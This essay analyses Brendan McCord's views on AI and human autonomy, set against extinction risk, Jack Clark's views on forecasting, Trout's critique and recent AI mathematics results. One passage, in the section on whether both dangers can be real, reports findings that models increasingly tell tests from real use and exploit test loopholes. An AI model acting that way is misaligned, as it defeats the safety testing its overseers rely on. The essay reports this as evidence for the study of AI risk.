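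McCord got the direction right but overstated the finding. The survey covered all of Germany and found a small gap, about 13% to 16% of a standard deviation, which he had called "a radically different response". Schmelz also asked about people's attitudes and deliberately did not ask whether they would comply. McCord may have heard newer results at Santa Fe, but other research on what people did offers little support for his version. *Social differences in COVID-19 vaccination status* reports lower vaccination rates in East Germany than in the West. *Widening East-West inequality in life expectancy in Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic* links the higher death rates of formerly communist countries in 2021 partly to low trust in government and poorer adherence to public health measures. People who object less to enforcement may still distrust the government that carries it out.

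Schmelz's survey suggests that the regime people grow up under can shape their attitude to enforcement thirty years later. But East Germans had lived under hard despotism, with constant surveillance and closed borders. Her results don't show that getting used to a convenient tool makes people more willing to accept orders.

### What he says about extinction when asked

McCord's hosts sometimes dismiss extinction risk more firmly than he does. In *the one thing you must never outsource*, Bi tells readers that the real risk of AI "isn't extinction". In his essay, McCord sympathizes with the concern about catastrophe and encourages work on it, but declines to focus on it alone.

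When McCord and Green spoke in September 2025, she suggested that the debate was moving away from existential risk and asked if he agreed. He said it was unknown. That week, by his count, 70 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had called for "red lines" that nobody should cross with AI, and he thought they were clearly worried about existential risk. The same week, he said, an American official had stated that this risk was not the focus and that the United States would not accept global governance of it. The official's name appears in the transcript as "Michael Kraft, CEOs", apparently a mishearing of Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. McCord didn't endorse either position. He compared some of AI's pioneers to Oppenheimer, in awe of their own creation, and moved on to autonomy without saying how likely he thought extinction was.

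The speakers at Skidmore also mentioned extinction risk without examining it. McCord said that people who discuss AI risk usually mean that "AI is going to kill us all", and blamed this on a narrow utilitarian outlook that turns moral questions into calculations. The moderator, Flagg Taylor, observed that McCord had "very casually tossed off" this scenario and suggested that they address it, but nobody did. Trout had already set it aside because he wanted to discuss what AI does to people when it works as intended.

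McCord was more definite about money. He told Green that existential risk had "really significant philanthropic backing" while human flourishing had far too little, and he urged donors to "get in the game". In his essay he put the pessimists' funding at $883 million over ten years, a figure later revised to about $1.5 billion, so "billions", the word he used at ARC, is generous. He may be right that flourishing gets less, but he gave Green no figure for it. The pessimists also have far less money than the industry they want to stop, since $1.5 billion is about 0.15 per cent of the trillion dollars he expects AI's builders to spend on computing.

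### Clark on drastic measures and forecasting

Years before he spoke with McCord in May 2026, Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the more seriously people take the premises of AI safety, the more willing they become to argue for drastic and dystopian measures, up to "kinetic action", meaning physical force. In the transcript of their conversation, published by the Cosmos Institute, McCord asks what had moved Clark away from such illiberal arguments, and whether events had changed or Clark had.

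Clark said that with age he had learned how complex and resilient the world is. He said younger people imagine many "pivotal acts", single moves that settle everything, but these are rare and very hard to carry out. He now preferred "interlocking stacks" of safety measures, none of which has to work alone. This brings him close to McCord's position, but McCord objects to drastic measures because he thinks they threaten freedom, while Clark objected mainly because they seldom succeed. Someone who gave up force only because it seldom works might return to it if a good opportunity appeared. McCord didn't ask about that before moving on to the subject of children.

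They disagreed more openly about forecasting. Clark wanted universities and governments to model what would happen if AI progress continued, and said that even 10 or 20 officials working on this full time would make Britain the best-prepared country in the world. McCord asked whether Madison, Hamilton and Jay, who wrote the Federalist Papers, should have spent more time on forecasting than on "the nature of man". Clark granted that questions about values matter, but said progress kept surprising even the laboratories. His team at Anthropic had written about AI systems' growing hacking ability and prepared for it, but the company's model Mythos still arrived "faster than we thought".

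McCord's example supports Clark's argument. Madison and his colleagues argued about human nature largely to predict how factions and ambitious officials would behave under a new constitution. McCord could still say that repeated surprises are a reason for humility about forecasts. One reader of the transcript drew that conclusion, recalling wrong predictions about the personal computer, the web and the smartphone, and thought strong pre-emptive action unwise. But if surprises keep arriving earlier than expected, as Mythos did, waiting is risky too.

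### Whether both dangers can be real

AI models' recent behavior in tests makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, which made reliable safety testing before release harder and meant that developers could miss dangerous capabilities. This behavior is a long way from extinction, but it can occur without anyone deferring to a model, so McCord's remedies for deference would not prevent it.

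Loss of control and loss of autonomy can both be real risks, and the same report lists them separately. Each could make the other worse. People who have stopped judging for themselves are less likely to notice when an AI system goes wrong, and a faulty system can do more damage if many people obey it. Extinction would also end everyone's autonomy, so to put autonomy first, McCord has to think that extinction is unlikely or that the measures against it would do too much harm.

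McCord argues mostly against the concentration of power, and here that concern conflicts with preventing extinction. A global halt needs an authority strong enough to stop every developer, which is close to what he fears most. Spreading AI among many independent developers, as he would prefer, makes it harder to stop any one of them from building something dangerous. Bourgon's worry about who would control a superintelligence suggests some common ground, since limits on the largest developers could serve both aims.

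### What he proposes in law

McCord says little about what the law should be. In the essay he favours "decentralized, evolutionary, and adaptive reform", and asks people to weigh particular risks against drastic countermeasures such as a world-state. At Skidmore he said that a fixed, centralised system would be "devastatingly bad" in a time of rapid change. When a moderator asked whether making AI systems conscious might be a way of regulating them, he said he wasn't sure he had a good answer. He told Clark that the proudest project 250 years ago was turning philosophy into law, and that today it is turning philosophy into code.

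These principles rule out a world government but settle little else. R. J. Snell raised a similar problem in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), arguing that McCord treats reason as an umpire between the camps, and that an umpire who doesn't know what the game is for can't judge it. Snell recommended Aristotle, but McCord had used Aristotle in Athens to describe the good life, so the criticism applies better to McCord's essay than to his thought as a whole. But even with a full account of the good life, a legislator wouldn't know how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of freedom.

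McCord proposes no laws in the essay, in Athens, at Skidmore or in the interview with Green. He worries that a few companies hold too much influence, but doesn't say whether governments should break them up or who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. This is surprising, because he criticises accelerationists for forgetting that Locke and Montesquieu relied on limited, constitutional government to guide progress.

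## What he wants built instead, and the objections to it

McCord's silence about new laws is partly deliberate. In 2026 the Cosmos Institute published his answers to readers, one of whom, Thomas Dias, had asked whether left and right might unite behind "sensible regulation" of AI. McCord replied that regulation is a poor tool for most of his concerns, and that people should ask what to build, fund and teach. He suggests AI that works like a market, AI that exposes people to disagreement, and a new kind of technologist to build both.

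### AI that works like a market

McCord and Trout debated at Skidmore whether AI would help people flourish. McCord opened by asking the audience to imagine Martian computer scientists who visit Earth looking for ways to improve their machines. The Martians would admire the human brain. They would also notice the marketplace, where strangers with different goals and different bits of knowledge had cooperated for centuries with nobody in charge. McCord borrowed the idea from the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan.

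McCord uses the term "inter-agent intelligence" for what the Martians noticed, which is intelligence that comes from many people or machines interacting rather than from one mind. He thinks the focus on chatbots, which imitate a person and talk to one user at a time, has narrowed people's idea of what AI could be.

His theory comes from two twentieth-century thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that each person knows things that no planner could collect, such as what they need and what they could do without. Prices let people use this knowledge together. When a metal runs short, its price rises, and buyers everywhere use less of it without having to know why. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, saw something similar in science. He compared researchers to people solving a puzzle in view of one another, so when one fits a piece, the others can see what to try next.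 Nobody directs them, but they make faster progress than they would alone.

McCord gave two examples, both from Jordan's work, of what AI could add. He would rather have AI help buyers and sellers find each other than predict what people want, as online shops now use it to do. He thinks people's preferences change too much with the moment for any company to gather enough data to predict them, and that trying would mean prying into their thoughts. The second example is a medical system in which doctors and devices exchange data and analysis. It would draw on blood tests, DNA, patients' surroundings and published research, and what doctors learned from one patient would improve the care of others.

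The medical example is barely a market. McCord calls cells and blood tests "producers", but a cell can't set a price or refuse a sale. A patient can do both, but McCord doesn't say whether patients would be paid or could withhold their data. Hospitals that pooled their records might get most of the benefit without prices. He admits that the engineering would be hard, because medical knowledge changes quickly, records contradict one another and competing institutions don't like to share.

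### Trout's case against him

Trout, who uses AI to develop drugs, granted that it would improve health and create abundance, but he worried about what happens when it works as intended. AI companies earn more when people use their products more, so he expected them to offer constant gratification. He also expected people to spend any time AI saves them on entertainment, and so lose the quiet hours in which they might learn music or mathematics, or come to understand themselves. He thought AI would make people more alike, because a model fitted to a huge body of data handles common cases best. And he thought a small elite, no better educated than anyone else, would write its own fashionable opinions into the algorithms.

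His evidence was mostly about phones and social media. He said Americans spent 4.5 hours a day on their smartphones and checked them 144 times, and that mental illness among teenagers had risen by 50% to 150%, depending on the condition, as social media spread. He called this a correlation, though he also spoke of a crisis that AI had "caused". His figures on schoolchildren's poor results in history and reading provide little evidence about AI, and he conceded that AI might not have started these declines.

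Trout's remedy was liberal education, the study of great books to learn how to think and live. He also wanted people to keep making the decisions in areas such as defence and the energy grid. With these safeguards, he said, people could use AI to flourish, but "despite AI, not because of it".

McCord answered that people also struggled at first with farming and city life, but gained enormously in the end. He thought social media might already be helping "very smart kids in poor countries". Trout replied that the printing press relieved a shortage of information, whereas people now have too much and would do best to turn off the computer. McCord's historical comparison works only if the harms are temporary, and he gave no reason to expect that.

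He also left unanswered Trout's point about incentives, the most damaging objection to a proposal based on markets. The companies that compete for people's attention are already in a market. They decide what to build based on what advertisers will pay, and nobody planned the overall result, so by Hayek's account this is a spontaneous order. McCord blames the small number of companies, but a hundred companies paid by the click would also chase clicks. He did say that making markets serve human flourishing takes "dedicated work by all of us", which suggests he doesn't expect markets to do it unaided.

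### Emergence, Aristotle and common ground

The speakers spent much of the debate on whether AI is intelligent. Trout said it is only a very complicated formula. He told a joke about chemical engineers who model a cow as a sphere, and added that even a far more detailed model would leave out most of the cow, because somebody has to choose what the model is for. He said an AI system can't choose its own purpose, so it can't begin anything.

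McCord replied with an example from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Models could add 30-digit numbers even though few such sums appear in their training data, so they had apparently worked out the procedure for addition. McCord called this "a rudimentary kind of intelligence" and suggested that it was emergent, meaning that it belonged to the whole system and not to any part. Under the test he proposed, a capability is emergent if it survives the removal of some parts, and if nobody can calculate it by adding up or averaging the programmed parts or trace it through particular chains of cause and effect. Trout answered that explaining human thought by neurons in this way lowers people to "something that's just material" rather than raising AI to intelligence.

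McCord then turned to Aristotle, who held that natural things have a source of motion within them while artefacts get their purpose from a maker. McCord thought the *Metaphysics* hinted at a third possibility, things that arise spontaneously, and wondered whether AI might be an artefact that starts to move itself. He admitted the textual support was "scanty". Trout said Aristotle only meant chance, as when a rock formation in New Hampshire happened to look like a man. Aristotle did think that some living things arise without seed, so McCord's reading has more support than Trout allowed. But Aristotle was writing about living matter, which is very different from software.

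Even if McCord won this argument, he would still face Trout's objection that if AI systems became better teachers and friends than any human, people might spend all their time with them and eventually die out for lack of interest in one another. McCord agreed that this was a new kind of challenge. Both men mentioned Rousseau's *amour-propre*, the desire for recognition from others. People may seek that recognition from a chatbot, though they don't seek it from a car.

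McCord and Trout agreed on much else. Both feared that AI would make opinions more uniform, and both thought that words like "learn" and "hallucination" make it sound too human. McCord also came to accept Trout's remedy, saying that "the only way through" seemed to be liberal education or individual autonomy. That supports Trout's "despite AI" position, because people who need an education to withstand AI are not being improved by it. McCord's best answer was that AI could help provide the education, but he said people were "barely scratching the surface of" this.

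### The claim about scientific reasoning

When the moderator asked McCord for a use of AI that troubled him, he first said that AI could find tumours, which doctors already knew how to do, but couldn't add to what anyone knew about cancer. "Today, we can't do the kind of reasoning that's necessary for scientific discovery," he said.

This was a reasonable description of AI in spring 2024, when the debate apparently took place. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the turning point in the summer of 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 63% of them fully solved. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge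 of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. AI can now do the kind of reasoning that discovery requires, at least in mathematics.

McCord had said "today" and never claimed the limit was permanent. In *3 steps to align AI with the ancient philosophy of human flourishing*, a Big Think video, he suggested that AI might one day study cancer as a human scientist would, "and maybe even much better". In the Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had seen AI "produce new mathematics".

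McCord has since drawn the line elsewhere, in his answers to readers. AI agents had just raised the highest known number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in eleven dimensions from 593 to 604. He called this impressive but closer to "normal science", work within an existing framework, than to a scientific revolution. He doubted that anyone yet knew how to test whether AI could judge which questions deserve a new field.

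The October results complicate this distinction. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used a trick he had relied on himself, on problems he said "could not be farther apart". Applying a known trick in unexpected places is still work within a framework, so McCord's distinction still holds. But most human scientists never start a field either, so it no longer separates AI from people.

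At Skidmore, McCord argued for inter-agent intelligence partly on the grounds that chatbots are good at automating what people know, whereas another kind of AI could create knowledge. Yet Leech and colleagues report that each October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, so these results didn't come from swarms of 10,000 agents like those behind some earlier work. Ordinary models can evidently discover a great deal without a market around them. McCord could reply that the models learned from generations of mathematicians correcting one another, which is Polanyi's republic of science, and Sauer's borrowed trick would support him. That reply is a good argument for keeping human science open, but a weaker one for redesigning AI.

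His case for autonomy never depended on the claim and may be stronger without it, because people have more reason to defer to a system that outperforms them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees a similar choice in mathematics. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to outsource the understanding too.

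The results are stronger evidence against Trout's earlier claim that AI "deals with the average or the mediocre", although he also predicted that it would speed up science.

### Truth-seeking AI

In his ARC talk, McCord responded to Elon Musk's call for truth-seeking AI by asking "what kind of truth?" A company or government could decide which answers are correct and train AI to give them. McCord called this an "AI ministry of truth". He thought it would do more than censor, because people who always got the same approved answer would gradually stop thinking of other answers.

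He prefers the account in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be right or partly right, and that even a false one forces people to remember why they believe the truth. He thought that without opposition, a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" that people repeat without understanding. McCord wants AI that sets competing views against each other. At Skidmore he said he would love to open Twitter and see one view and then the other.

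Mill's own argument raises a difficulty, because he thought people should hear an opponent's case from someone who believes it and defends it in earnest, not just from their own teachers. A chatbot that summarises both sides is much more like the teacher. Someone must also decide which questions have two sides. McCord limited his wish to questions "subject to different reasoned views", rather than matters of plain fact, but people often disagree about which is which. Whoever decides has some of the power he wants to deny a ministry of truth.

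McCord told the Skidmore student who asked about flattened opinion that a model trained on so many documents could in theory be a "Millian diversity engine", but that in practice it presents one view as if it were a neutral judgment.

His example, that models are harsher on capitalism than on communism, concerns slant, which is a different fault from uniformity. A model could favour socialism and still explain the case for markets well to anyone who asked. Mill would worry more about an even-handed model that gave everyone the same careful answer. Correcting the slant might make uniformity worse if every company settled on the same approved balance. McCord cited two questions from memory, without naming a model or giving the exact wording, which isn't enough to establish either fault. A proper test would ask several models matching questions about capitalism and communism, phrased in many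 ways, and count how often the answers differed in substance as well as in tone.

The October mathematics counts against a strong version of Trout's view that training smears out the best documents, because Sauer's unusual trick survived training and a model used it twice. Models may keep rare ideas but seldom offer them unprompted. If so, some of the uniformity comes from what people ask, and tools could help people ask differently. Cosmos has funded one called Priori, which points out hidden assumptions while someone uses an AI model. It also funded DeliberationBench, which compares AI's persuasive effect with that of discussion among diverse people.

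McCord has also suggested a more ambitious use. He told a reader that every research community has unwritten rules about what counts as evidence and who may criticise whom, and that AI could make these rules visible. In medicine, for example, it might show that a field favours what is easy to measure over what patients report. This seems more useful than showing two sides of every question, because it could reveal a side nobody had thought to include.

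### The philosopher-builder

McCord expects philosopher-builders to make these things. He earlier called them "philosopher-entrepreneurs" in his essay for the Cosmos Institute about the Mill Fellowship, a programme he created with the Mercatus Center to give founders time for philosophy.

In *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, another Big Think video, he contrasts the philosopher-builder with Plato's philosopher-king, who discovers the truth and then rules by it. The king imposes order from above, which the Greeks called *taxis*, while philosopher-builders produce order from below, or *cosmos*, because each has only "a sliver of the truth" and offers people a tool they can choose whether to use. He says most technologists he meets are too absorbed in technical puzzles to ask what they are building for, as he was when he was younger, or they think only computable questions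 matter, or they dismiss philosophy as out of date.

McCord's model is Benjamin Franklin, who founded a library based on the idea that knowledge should not belong to the authorities. The example is good, but McCord overstates it. In the video he calls Franklin's library the "first public library system", but it was a subscription library, as McCord says elsewhere. He also credits Franklin with putting the ideas of Locke and Montesquieu into the US Constitution, though others did most of that work.

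The institutions he admires fit less well. He told the ARC audience that Cambridge's mathematics course, the Tripos, trained the engineers of the Industrial Revolution, that MIT's Radiation Laboratory turned physicists into inventors who won the Second World War, and that Chicago's economists freed markets on five continents. He was more careful with Green, crediting the Tripos only with preparing the second industrial revolution. All three joined theory to practice, but the Radiation Laboratory, which the US government funded to develop radar, did little to make physicists question the purpose of their work. In McCord's terms, it gave them more agency than autonomy, and it was also *taxis*. Chicago's economists did have a view of what a good society needs, but some of their best-known reforms took place under a dictatorship in Chile.

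Cosmos's own programmes are much smaller. McCord and Green discussed its fast grants of $2,000 to $10,000, which it developed with the economist Tyler Cowen. These had gone to 100 projects in a year, for a total of $1 million at most. By the end of 2025 Cosmos counted 140 grant recipients, 14 seminars that year, 16 fellows and 34 research papers. It had also backed eight people to start companies and begun a separate $1 million programme for truth-seeking AI. McCord, who helps to teach Cosmos's Oxford seminar, told Green that the university should create a degree combining the humanities with AI engineering as a successor to its famous course in philosophy, politics and economics.

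These figures count activity and don't show whether anyone has become more autonomous. McCord acknowledged in his 2025 letter that truth-seeking and autonomy "don't map easily" onto technical choices.

He is less clear about money. He told Green that founders with a bold philosophical vision would increasingly succeed in business, citing Vitalik Buterin, whose paper proposing the cryptocurrency network Ethereum persuaded talented people to work for him without pay. But he also described a former OpenAI team leader who came to the HAI Lab to study how machines could help people become virtuous, research that he said no company's business model would support. If the market won't pay for work on the most important questions, philosopher-builders will need donors, who will influence which philosophies get built.

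### Whose philosophy?

Turner Halle raised that worry about Cosmos's values. He wrote that not everyone shares its commitment to truth-seeking, autonomy and decentralisation, and that China's AI strategy is just as coherent and philosophical but starts from different premises. He asked how McCord could argue for his philosophy without "replacing one set of defaults with another".

McCord agreed that the principles are substantive commitments, but said they matter mainly as conditions that keep moral life from "collapsing into force or drift". He defended autonomy with his argument about endorsement. He extended that argument to believers who submit to God's commands, saying that someone who freely chooses to submit differs fundamentally from someone who never had a choice. He conceded to those who put social harmony first that no life goes well in a disordered society, but said harmony is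 only imposed coordination unless people can help judge its terms.

He defended truth-seeking by arguing that any framework worth following must make it possible to discover its mistakes. He said decentralisation followed from this, because nobody is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone, and because it lets people try things, fail and leave before a mistake affects everyone. He expects China's strategy to be brittle because it gives up this ability to correct itself, though he called that "a bet, not a proof". He denied that Cosmos was offering a final doctrine for every civilisation.

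The reply works best for truth-seeking, because anyone who argues for a rival set of values already appeals to reasons and would find it hard to say that those reasons needn't be true.

McCord's argument only partly supports autonomy, because people can freely commit themselves to a teacher or a tradition, as a monk does with a vow of obedience. McCord has shown that people need the freedom to refuse, but not that they should want the lifelong self-direction that Cosmos promotes.

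Decentralisation is the hardest to defend as a condition of moral life. McCord said he would take seriously any evidence that it produced worse results in a domain he cared about. That openness is admirable, but it makes decentralisation a policy to judge case by case, much as his critics would judge regulation. The principles can also conflict. When another reader asked about relations between states, McCord acknowledged that respecting a nation's self-determination may mean tolerating a government that suppresses its citizens' autonomy. He recommended strengthening the local associations between the citizen and the state, but such a government is unlikely to leave them alone.
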